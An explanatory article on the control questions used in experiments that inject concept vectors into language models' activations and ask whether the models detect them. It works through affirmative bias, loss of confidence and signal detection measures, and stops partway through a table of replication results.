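# Control questions in yes-or-no tests of perturbed language models: detection, a lean toward yes, or lost confidence

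## What is tested when a perturbed model is asked a yes-or-no question?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, process text using internal states made of numbers, which a researcher with access can change while the model runs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed a new kind of experiment in which they alter a model's internal state, ask the model whether it notices anything, and count how often it answers "yes". If the answers track the alterations, the model may have some access to its own workings, which would give people some reason to take its reports about itself seriously. But an alteration can also lead to a "yes" without the model detecting it. It may incline the model to say "yes" to any question, or make it less sure of a "no" that it would normally give with confidence. To tell these cases apart, experimenters ask control questions,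 whose correct answers stay the same however the internal state is altered.

### From activations to a "yes"

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. This running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers at any point in the process are the model's activations. A perturbation is any deliberate change an experimenter makes to the activations while the model processes text.

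After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. To turn the scores into probabilities it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. When only "yes" and "no" are in play, the probability of "yes" depends on a single quantity, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Call this yes-no logit difference *d*:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

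Suppose *d* is −3. Then e³ is about 20.1, and the probability of "yes" is 1/21.1, or 4.7%. When *d* is zero, the two answers are equally likely, and when it is above zero, "yes" is more likely. A model's default answer is the one it gives when unperturbed. If *d* is −3 without any perturbation, the default is "no", but an experimenter who samples replies in proportion to their probabilities will still see "yes" about once in 21 tries.

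### How a concept gets into the activations

Concept injection is a perturbation that adds a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. The vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the list of activations it is added to. The broader technique is called steering because it tends to shift what the model writes toward the concept.

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first published in October 2025. The recipe for the vectors is simple. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply begins. He recorded the same thing for a list of 100 baseline words, from desks to enigmas, took the mean, and subtracted it:

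v(bread) = a(bread) − mean of a(other words)

These requests all ask for information and name a thing, and in each a reply is about to start. The subtraction removes what they have in common and leaves something particular to bread. To inject the concept, Lindsey multiplied the vector by a number, the injection strength, and added the result to the residual stream at the same layer the vector came from. Strength scales differ between papers, so a strength of 2 in one experiment may not match a strength of 2 in another.

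The resulting vector may not represent only "bread" to the model, since Lindsey concedes that the vectors may carry other meanings. If part of the vector happens to promote agreement, injecting it pushes the model toward answering "yes" as well as toward the concept of bread.

### The "injected thoughts" experiment

Lindsey's prompt presents the user as an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's activations. The researcher says he will do so on 50% of trials and use the rest as controls. The model replies "Ok", and the researcher then asks the detection question, which is the one under test, "Do you detect an injected thought?" He also asks what the thought is about, if there is one. The injection starts at the blank line before the detection question and continues through the whole reply.

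Lindsey made vectors for 50 words and tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the depth of each model, with 50 trials for every combination. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, and then name the right concept. The grader rejected replies in which the model first said "bread" and then reported a thought about bread, because the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

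Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the model at a strength of 2. Injected with "constellations", it wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and went on to mention Orion and the Big Dipper. When the injection was weak, the model mostly just denied detecting a thought. With "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept took over the reply. With "poetry", for example, the model began to talk about poetry as a living breath.

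In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one, and neither did the other production models. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the default toward "no" is strong. It is also slightly strange, because a model that relied on the announced 50% chance of an injection and had no information about its own state would have no reason to prefer "no". The default seems to come largely from the training that follows initial pretraining on text. Models with only pretraining gave false alarms fairly often, and none produced more correct detections than false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms.

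The 20% may be somewhat high, since it is the best result from a sweep over layers and strengths, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. However, a later run of 50 trials with a slightly different prompt gave 18%, so luck in the sweep cannot account for much. The injection plainly causes the large change from no "yes" in 100 trials to one success in five, but how it does so remains open.

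### Three routes from an injection to a "yes"

A perturbed model might answer "yes" for three reasons. The first is detection, in which some process in the model registers that its activations don't fit the text it has read, and the model reports this by answering "yes". The second is an affirmative shift, a push toward "yes" of similar size on every question. The third is loss of confidence, in which the perturbation disrupts the computation behind the answer and shrinks the yes-no logit difference toward zero, so a model that would nearly always have said "no" now sometimes says "yes". Lindsey groups the last two as an "uninteresting explanation" of his results, and he checked for them by applying the same injections while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

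A model that says "yes" only because it leans toward that answer could still go on to name the injected concept, such as "constellations". The concept's vector is still in its activations, and steering toward a concept makes a model talk about it. Lindsey himself says that once the model has claimed to notice something, it is not surprising that it then talks about the injected word. So however the injection produced the "yes", ordinary steering could then produce the right word, and the reply would pass the grader. The experiment's evidence for detection therefore depends almost entirely on the "yes".

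A smaller test in the same work produced more "yes" answers with little sign of detection. Lindsey dropped the explanation about injected thoughts and asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Affirmative answers rose from 20% without injection to 42% with it, in 50 trials. Only two of the 50 replies, one about amphitheaters and one about memories, suggested any awareness of what he had injected. He did not ask the model to name anything, so the lack of such signs in the other replies is weak evidence against detection. Still, at most two of the roughly eleven additional affirmative replies look like detection.

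Lindsey also considered a less direct explanation, in which the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, and answering "yes" lets it do so. To test this, he changed the end of the prompt so that a model answering "no" would also get to talk about a concept of its choice. The success rate in this run was 18%, about the same as before. This is decent evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shift toward "yes" or a loss of confidence, since neither depends on what the model gets to say next.

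### Agreement without content in surveys

Survey researchers have dealt with a version of this problem, which they call acquiescence, for decades. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) quotes the standard definition from the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick, the tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and his estimate that the effect is around 10%. Explanations include politeness, deference to the interviewer, and a wish to save effort.

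The classic remedy is to word half the items in reverse. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give an example from a scale for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be easily upset. "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" a reverse one. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. If θ is the person's real level of the trait, b the lean toward agreeing, and m the midpoint of the scale, the average answers come out as

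forward items: θ + b
reverse items: 2m − θ + b

A lean toward yes raises both averages, while a stronger trait raises the forward average and lowers the reverse one. Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait, measured from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the lean. Suppose a person averages 4.5 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lean is (4.5 + 3.5)/2 − 3 = 1, and the trait is 3 + (4.5 − 3.5)/2 = 3.5. Using the forward items alone would have given a trait score of 4.5.

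The psychologist Douglas Jackson showed what can go wrong without such items. He wrote a reversed version of a questionnaire on authoritarianism, in which every statement meant the opposite of the original, and gave both versions to the same people. Their scores on the two versions rose and fell together when they should have moved in opposite directions. Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. As *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* recounts, Hill and Roberts randomly assigned people to opposite-keyed versions of yes-no questions and found that acquiescence had inflated survey estimates of how many people hold conspiratorial beliefs.

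Reverse-worded items correct only roughly for acquiescence, the lean toward yes. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on short personality tests, points out that they would remove it completely only if forward and reverse items invited agreement equally and people acquiesced in the same way whether or not an item contained a negation. Neither condition is likely to hold, but the lean can't be measured at all without both kinds of item.

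A control question works roughly like a reverse item in a survey, in that it can reveal a lean toward "yes" without interference from detection. But survey researchers worry about a habit respondents already have, whereas the main worry with concept injection is that the injection itself creates the lean. The survey formula also has a term for a constant lean but none for loss of confidence, which would pull both forward and reverse answers toward the midpoint and so be mistaken for a weaker trait.

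### Which way unperturbed models lean

Language models mostly lean toward "no" on yes-or-no questions, even though they learn from text written by people, who tend to lean toward "yes". 404 Media reported on a study of moral dilemmas in which people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between a question and its inverse. For four language models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, and the models tended to say "no" whatever the question.

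It is harder to say whether this is a lean toward the word "no" or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes, and the evidence is mixed. Braun gave five models questions from nine legal-text tasks, seven of them in English, in a neutral form ("Valid" or "Void"?) and then in yes-or-no forms. In English, answers equivalent to the second option, which the yes-or-no forms expressed as "no", rose by 31% to 203%. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish. Braun also asked whether the model *disagreed* that the clause was valid, and concluded that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

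The counts do not really support that conclusion. In the "disagree" wording, a "no" stands for the first option, so the natural comparison is with how often the model chose the first option in the neutral form. Braun instead compares it with how often the model chose the second. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral form, but only 1,390 times when choosing it required a "no". All five models show a similar drop. They moved toward rejecting the proposition in both wordings, even when rejecting it required a "yes".

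Other experiments do find a lean toward the word "No". Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge whether news headlines were positive. With the neutral letters K and L as answers, the models called 24.6% of headlines positive, against 39.9% on a graded scale, which suggests a lean toward the negative verdict. When "No" was the answer that meant "positive", the figure rose to 59.3%. The same models therefore seem to lean toward both the negative verdict and the word "No".

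*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) more thoroughly separated the pull toward an answer word from the pull toward a verdict, in 1.35 million trials on ten newer models. The trials varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option was listed first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.70 on the answer word, toward "no", and almost none on the verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had almost none on the word and +0.42 on the verdict, toward affirming. So not every model leans toward "no" on both the word and the verdict, and some newer models have an affirmative lean that swapping "yes" and "no" would not reveal.

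On plain yes-or-no questions, models have still leaned toward "no" overall. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*) put moral vignettes to eight recent models in six languages, and all 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no". The average lean was −0.11, which means that a model asserted a given judgment about 22 percentage points less often when that required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". On rating scales, models don't lean in a common direction. Meyer and colleagues found both yea-sayers and nay-sayers among 56 models, and attributed 81–90% of the variation between models on a personality inventory to such response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Experimenters therefore need to measure the lean in the model and question format they are using, rather than assume it from the literature.

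In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, had it wrong, or lacked the relevant knowledge, then compared yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions of each. The extra lean toward "no" in the yes-or-no format was strongest where knowledge was missing, appearing in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. When models could also call a question unanswerable, "no" answers moved to that option more readily than "yes" answers did. Models therefore seem to use "no" partly as a default when they lack the relevant knowledge. If they do the same when asked about injected thoughts, even a model with no access to its own activations would correctly answer "no" on every trial without an injection, and that perfect record would not be evidence of introspection.

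## How would detection, a lean toward yes and lost confidence each change the answers?

Detection, a lean toward yes and lost confidence can each turn a model's "no" into a "yes" on the detection question. Their effects on other questions differ, in ways that depend on what the model would have answered without the perturbation. A little algebra makes these differences easier to see, though nobody has shown that perturbations act on models as simply as the algebra assumes.

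### One equation for the three routes

Let *g* be the yes-no logit difference on some question before the perturbation. (This is the *d* of the previous section, with a new letter because *d′* has a fixed meaning of its own below.) Write the difference after the perturbation as

g′ = k·g + b + s

The affirmative shift, *b*, adds the same number of logits toward yes on every question. Loss of confidence is represented by *k*, which multiplies the model's original lead for whichever answer it favoured. When *k* is 1 the lead is unchanged, and when *k* is 0.2 only a fifth of it remains. The specific effect, *s*, applies only to the detection question. It would include any effect of detection, but also the effect of any other difference between that question and the controls, so a positive *s* does not prove introspection.

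The table shows how each effect alone would change the answers to four made-up questions. The firm "no" control could be "Is the Earth flat?", the firm "yes" control could be "Is the Earth round?", and the undecided control could be a question of taste.

| Question | Before | Push (b = +5) | Compression (k = 0.2) | Detection (s = +5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question | −4 | +1 | −0.8 | +1 |
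| Firm "no" control | −10 | −5 | −2 | −10 |
| Undecided control | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm "yes" control | +8 | +13 | +1.6 | +8 |

On the detection question, a push and real detection both raise the chance of a "yes" from 1.8% to 73%. Compression raises it to 31%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for weak detection.

The firm "no" control helps, but it can't separate a push (*b*) from compression (*k*). Suppose its logit rises from −10 to −5. That could be a push of 5, compression with *k* = 0.5, or a mixture such as *k* = 0.7 and *b* = 2. Suppose the same injection also moves the detection question from −4 to +1. A push of 5 would explain that whole change. Compression alone would only bring the detection question to −2, so the other 3 logits would be an effect specific to that question. Asking twenty more questions that all start at −10 wouldn't help, because each gives the same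 equation with the same two unknowns.

Controls with other default answers can separate a lean toward yes from lost confidence. On an undecided question, neither answer starts ahead, so lost confidence has no effect and any movement comes from the lean, *b*. On a firm "yes" question, the two effects move the answer in opposite directions, which is why some experimenters invert their questions so that "yes" becomes the obvious answer. They also measure logits, which can reveal shifts that a count of answers would miss. In the table, the push moves the firm "no" control by 5 logits, yet the model still says "yes" to it less than 1% of the time.

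*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used controls of all these kinds with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The controls were 16 questions with a firm "no", 8 with a firm "yes", and 6 without a correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On the detection question, the default was near zero when the prompt included a poetic text about salience and attention. The model gave "yes" a probability of 47% with no injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. Loss of confidence could only have moved it toward 50%, and a shift toward "yes" would have raised it, so *b* and *s* together must have been negative for that prompt.

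### Reading the three terms off the controls

With enough controls, an experimenter can plot *g′* against *g* and draw a line through the points. The line's slope is *k*, its height at *g* = 0 is *b*, and the detection question lies a distance *s* above it.

Neuroscientists do much the same when they stimulate an animal's brain during a task. In *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence*, Histed and Miller (2006) had monkeys look at two remembered spots in the order they had appeared, and plotted the monkeys' choices against the time between the two spots. Stimulation shifted the curve at 25 of 55 sites, so the monkeys favoured one order. It did not make them significantly worse at telling which spot came first, which would have flattened the curve. Stimulation can also have both effects at once. Doi, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The caudate nucleus contributes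 causally to decisions that balance reward and uncertain visual information*, stimulated a deeper part of the brain while monkeys judged which way dots were moving. Stimulation tended both to shift the monkeys' choices toward one side and to make them less sensitive to the motion.

Even a clean shift is ambiguous when there is only one curve. According to *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, such a shift combines a bias in what the animal perceives with a bias in how it decides, and a single curve gives only their sum. An experimenter who asks only the detection question likewise cannot separate *b* from *s*.

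A shortcut is to subtract the shift on a control from the shift on the detection question, as Sridharan does in *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of concept injection in open models. This cancels *b* completely, but it only cancels *k* if the two questions have the same default:

difference in shifts = s − (1 − k)·(g of the detection question − g of the control)

In the compression column, the detection question rises by 3.2 logits and the firm "no" control by 8. Subtracting the control's rise from the detection question's gives −4.8, even though the specific effect *s* is zero. If *s* had been 4.8 logits, the difference would have been zero, and an experimenter could have concluded that there was no specific effect. If the control starts at −4, like the detection question, the subtraction gives *s* whatever the values of *b* and *k*. A matched control is therefore enough to estimate the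 specific effect, but finding out what makes up the rest of the shift requires controls with a range of defaults.

Another test uses only the order of the questions. Adding a constant to every *g*, or multiplying every *g* by the same positive number, leaves that order unchanged. Only *s* can move one question past another, as in the last column, where the detection question starts below the undecided control and ends above it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses this kind of argument on models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models often ranked the texts the wrong way round, preferring "AI" more strongly for the human texts. A general lean toward "human" could not have caused this, because it would have shifted all the texts equally.

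### Where a push and a compression could come from

Both terms could plausibly arise from how a model computes its answer. In the last step, the model multiplies its final activations by a fixed list of weights for each word to get that word's logit. If an experimenter adds a vector just before this step, each logit changes by the vector multiplied by that word's weights. The yes-no difference then changes by the same amount on every question, which is a pure *b*. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model that works this way.

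Real models also normalise: they rescale the activations to a standard size before the last step. Adding a vector usually makes the list of activations longer, in the geometric sense, so the rescaling shrinks everything that was already there, including the model's lead for "no". If the added vector is at right angles to the original activations and *r* times as long, then

k = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A vector as long as the activations gives *k* = 0.71, and one about five times as long gives 0.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at extreme strengths the logits stop depending on the prompt. In the equation, *k* falls to zero and *b* depends only on the injected vector. Most experiments inject at an earlier layer, so the perturbation passes through further layers that can treat different questions differently. A single *k* and *b* for all questions is therefore at best an approximation.

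Models seem to use the same rescaling to regulate their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the final layer, which write in directions that hardly favour any word over another. Their output mainly changes the scale of the activations, which changes all the logits through normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account with versions of GPT-2 that have no normalisation. Switching off the three strongest entropy neurons substantially changed the original model's prediction error but hardly affected these versions. An injection that excited such neurons could lower *k* without favouring "yes".

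Compression alone, however, can't make "yes" the more likely answer. A positive *k* brings *g* closer to zero but never past it, so a model that always gives its top-scoring answer would keep answering "no". It would say "yes" more often only if the experimenter samples replies in proportion to their probabilities. Lindsey sampled this way for his success rates, but he produced the transcripts in his figures by taking the most likely word at each step, and some of those also claim a detection. This is some evidence against pure compression, but little evidence against a mixture of compression and a push toward "yes", because compression reduces the push needed to change the answer. A push of 1 logit alone moves *g* for the detection question from −4 to −3, and the model still says "no" about 95% of the time. Combined with *k* = 0.2, the same push moves *g* to +0.2, and "yes" becomes the top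 answer.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a control in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether it believes that 1+1=3, while the experimenters injected vectors at three layers and four strengths. They measured log P(yes) − log P(no), which equals the yes-no logit difference. It averaged −0.006, and they concluded that the injections create no affirmative bias. But a model working normally should score far below zero on this question. A score of zero means that the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, which is what an almost complete loss of confidence would look like. A change of −0.006 from the unperturbed value would support their conclusion, but the stated formula doesn't subtract that value. The signals on the control and detection questions also had a correlation of 0.999 across conditions, so the same process probably moved both.

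### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to notice something from the readiness to say so. Signal detection theory pictures an observer who receives some amount of evidence on each trial and says "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from trial to trial, and it tends to be higher when a signal is present. The hit rate *H* is how often the observer says "yes" when there is a signal, and the false-alarm rate *FA* how often when there is none. Sensitivity and criterion are

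d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA))

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means a reluctance to say "yes".

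Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, applied this to people who were judging the lengths of lines when an unexpected shape appeared on the screen. They asked, "Did you notice anything unusual?", much as Lindsey later asked Claude. In one experiment, 71% of those shown a shape said "yes", as did 7.2% of those shown none. This gives *d′* ≈ 2.0 and *c* = 0.45, so people were good at telling whether a shape had appeared but somewhat reluctant to say "yes". In another experiment, 63.6% of the people who denied noticing a line still picked the side it had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

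A single accuracy figure can hide such differences in language models too. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely calls the tool, while the other calls it on most examples. Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by adding a vector to the activations. For one Mistral model, *c* fell from +0.39 to −0.13 and the share of examples on which it called the tool rose from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by about 3 points. This shows that an affirmative shift is a realistic worry, but they chose the vector to have this effect, so we can't infer how often an ordinary concept vector would do the same.

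When a rate is exactly zero or one, *z* is infinite and the formulas need a small correction. The usual one, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses for refusals, is to add half a response to each count. With this correction, Lindsey's best result, about 10 successes in 50 injected trials and no false alarms in 100 others, gives *d′* ≈ 1.8 and *c* ≈ 1.7. That would mean decent sensitivity and a very strict criterion. The exact values are not very reliable, because they depend largely on the half false alarm added by the correction.

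The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally with and without a signal. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a study of how well models' confidence tracks correct answers, found that this was false for every model it tested. When the spreads differ, a change in the criterion alone can change the *d′* computed from a single pair of rates. In the same study, sampling temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant and so acts like *k*, changed both sensitivity and criterion.

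### Why trials without an injection are not enough

A more basic problem is that counting false alarms on trials without an injection misses both the shift toward "yes" and the loss of confidence, because these occur only with an injection. On trials without one, *b* is 0 and *k* is 1, however large the bias is on injected trials. Lindsey's zero false alarms in 100 such trials therefore rule out a standing habit of saying "yes", but not either effect of the injection.

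With the made-up numbers, a pure push raises the rate of "yes" answers to the detection question from 1.8% without injection to 73% with it. Using these as the false-alarm and hit rates gives *d′* = 2.7, although the model detects nothing. That is higher than the sensitivity of the people in Nartker and colleagues' experiment. Pure compression gives *d′* = 1.6. In a real example, affirmative answers to Lindsey's question about "anything unusual" rose from 20% to 42%, which gives *d′* = 0.64, although few of the extra ones looked like detection.

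This problem is smaller in tests of people looking at a screen. A red line gives them something to see, and there is little reason to think that it also makes them agree with unrelated statements. An injection, however, alters the same system that decides between "yes" and "no", so the test needs control questions that the model answers under the same injection. If a control also starts at −4, a lean toward "yes" or lost confidence raises "yes" equally on both questions and *d′* is zero, whereas real detection leaves "yes" on the control at 1.8%.

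Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, ran both kinds of check. They randomly deleted activations or added random noise to them while a model read a sentence, then asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Without a perturbation, none of their eight models said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most of them said it at least 66% of the time for deletion and 95.9% for noise. They counted only each model's top-scoring answer, so compression alone could not have produced those figures. A push toward "yes" could have, but they ruled it out with control questions asked under the same perturbations. Control questions can also reveal such a push. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found far more "yes" answers under injection to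 some absurd questions that resembled the detection question more closely than ordinary factual controls do.

### A smaller gap, higher entropy and random scatter

Writers often describe loss of confidence as "entropy", "noise" or "confusion", but these can be different things. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the words it could say next. Suppose the model gives "no" 98.2% and "yes" 1.8%, and an injection then moves half of each probability to the word "bread". Entropy rises from 0.13 to about 1.1 bits, but *g* does not change because "no" is still 55 times as likely as "yes". Conversely, if the model puts 99% on "poetry" and divides the remaining 1% equally between "yes" and "no", *g* goes to zero while entropy falls to 0.09 bits.

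Despite its title, *Introspection or entropy?* measures only the yes-no gap, and Sridharan leaves testing entropy over all words to future work. *Introspection or confusion?*, an earlier experiment on small open models, argues that the gap stays meaningful even when neither "yes" nor "no" is among the likeliest words. The gap can still be calculated then, but it compares two answers the model would hardly ever give. Lindsey saw replies at high strengths that were neither affirmative nor negative. Experimenters should therefore report the combined probability of "yes" and "no" alongside the gap.

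Random scatter is harder to spot. *Introspection or confusion?* argues that noise from a generic perturbation will bring a strongly negative gap closer to zero. But noise that is as likely to raise *g* as to lower it does not change the average. Suppose that an injection adds 5 logits on half the trials and subtracts 5 on the other half. The gap on the detection question is then +1 or −9, which still averages −4, but the model now says "yes" on 37% of trials. On the firm "yes" control, "yes" falls slightly, from 99.97% to 97.6%. In a count of answers this looks like a loss of confidence, although the average gap is unchanged on every question. Noise in the activations can also cause true compression, because it makes them longer and normalisation then shrinks the original signal, so an experimenter may well find both at once.

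Scatter can also come from differences between the injected vectors, even if nothing in the model is random. An experiment with 50 concepts uses 50 vectors, and some may push toward "yes" and others toward "no". The average push could be zero while a sizeable minority of injections still produce a "yes". Experimenters can check for this by also injecting each concept on a matched control question and comparing the two questions concept by concept. If the vectors that push toward "yes" on the detection question do so by the same amount on the control, the "yes" answers come from the vectors' own lean.

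## What did the first control with strong "no" defaults show, and was it replicated?

Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" under the same injections, and the model did not say "yes" more often than usual. Lederman and Mahowald later asked two large open models the same questions and got much the same result, with a couple of exceptions.

### Twenty questions with the answer "no"

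Ten of Lindsey's 20 questions are about facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, whether Australia is larger than Asia, and whether most spiders have six legs. The other ten are about the model itself, such as "Are you a human?", "Do you get tired?" and "Do you have a special interest in fruits?"

At a strength of 2, which gave the 20% success rate in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 answered coherently and did not answer "yes" more often. At high strengths, its replies were incoherent and were neither a "yes" nor a "no", so the lack of extra "yes" answers there proves little. The model also mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength went up, so the vectors were affecting what it wrote.

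These questions suit the test because Opus 4.1 normally answers the detection question with a firm "no" too. If an injection overcomes that "no" by pushing the model toward "yes" or by weakening its confidence, it should also produce some "yes" answers to other questions with a firm "no". Their clear answers also help. If a model injected with "bread" answers "yes" when asked whether it enjoys baking, the concept itself may have changed the answer, but bread has no bearing on whether Australia is larger than Asia.

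The questions about the model test whether an injection weakens trained denials. Developers train chatbots to deny having a body, senses or human feelings, and the "no" to the detection question may come partly from the same training. An injection that weakened such denials could make the model claim both that it gets tired and that it detects a thought. Purely factual questions would not reveal this effect.

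The result rules out the crudest objection, that an injection at strength 2 makes Opus 4.1 agree with whatever it is asked. It also rules out a general lean toward "yes" or loss of confidence large enough to explain the 20%, provided the model's "no" was about as firm on the control questions as on the detection question. Such a shift should then have turned about 20% of the control answers into "yes" too. But if the model's "no" was much firmer on the control questions, the same shift could have produced too few "yes" answers to notice, as Sridharan objects in *Introspection or entropy?*.

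Lindsey does not report the logits that would show how firm the defaults were. He also shows this control only for Opus 4.1, and not for Opus 4, which did about as well in the main experiment. The control would have been particularly useful on the variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, since some of them gave many false alarms and so presumably had a weaker "no". If he ran 50 trials per condition, as in the main experiment, even 50 straight "no" answers would be compatible with a true "yes" rate of almost 6%. It is also unclear how he graded the control, because his published criterion for affirmative answers is whether the model claimed to notice an injected thought, which would not work for a question about spiders.

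### Can a general effect fit all of Lindsey's results?

Lindsey found that an injection can produce "yes" answers without much sign of detection when affirmative answers to his question about "anything unusual" rose from 20% to 42%. The equation from the previous section, in which *b* is the push toward "yes" and *k* the compression, gives a rough estimate of whether the same effect could explain the main result. The table below uses a starting rate of 3% on the detection question, the highest rate reasonably consistent with zero false alarms in 100 trials, and a hypothetical control question that starts at −10 logits. In each case, the effect is just large enough to raise 20% to 42%.

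| | "Anything unusual?" | Detection question | Control starting at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 20% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Push only (*b* = 1.06) | 42% | 8% | 0.01% |
| Compression only (*k* = 0.23) | 42% | 31% | 9% |
| Mixture (*k* = 0.5, *b* = 0.37) | 42% | 20% | 1% |
| Lindsey's result | 42% | about 20% | no increase |

A push of this size is too small to explain the main result. Compression is large enough, but it should have produced a noticeable number of "yes" answers in the control, unless the model's "no" was far firmer than −10. The mixture fits all the results, but it is an unlikely explanation because it needs a false-alarm rate at the top of the plausible range and assumes that the injection affects every question in the same way. Still, its fit means that the published answer rates don't rule out a general effect on all questions.

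Some of Lindsey's other results make the mixture less plausible. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The direction of the vector therefore matters a great deal. If compression came only from the vector's length, through the rescaling described in the previous section, a random vector of the same length would cause just as much of it. Reversing the concept vectors worked about as well as injecting them normally, though at a strength of 4. If all the concept vectors shared a push toward "yes", reversing them should have pushed the model toward "no". This doesn't exclude a push that varies between concepts, because reversing a mixed set of pushes gives another mixed set.

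Macar, Lindsey and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Like Opus 4.1, both models still detected injections, at moderate rates and without false alarms, when they could talk about a concept of their choice after a "no". They also still detected injections when the prompt offered a reward for detecting one and a penalty for mentioning any concept. That prompt should have discouraged "yes" answers if the models had been giving them only to be able to mention the concept. As with Claude, the open question, here worded "Notice anything unusual?", was a poor test of detection, with more false alarms and fewer detections than the original prompt in both models.

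### The replication in Qwen and Llama

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. Unlike Lindsey, they counted a claim of detection even when the model named the wrong concept.

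How often the models claimed detection depended heavily on the layer. Averaged over strengths, the rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama, and both peaked at layer 30. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

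For the control, they asked each model Lindsey's 20 questions without the story about injected thoughts. They used the 10 concepts that each model had detected most often, which was sensible because those vectors are the most likely to contain a push toward "yes". They injected each concept's vector at 15 layers and 5 strengths, which gave 750 trials per question and 15,000 per model.

Almost all of the "no" defaults stayed "no" under injection. The table gives the rate of "yes" under injection for some of the questions that both models answered "no" beforehand.

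| Subject of the question | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| A special interest in fruits | 22.7% | 0.7% |
| Snakes having eyelids | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Being able to smell or hear | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Getting tired | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Breathing underwater | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Being a human | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Australia being larger than Asia | 0.0% | 0.0% |

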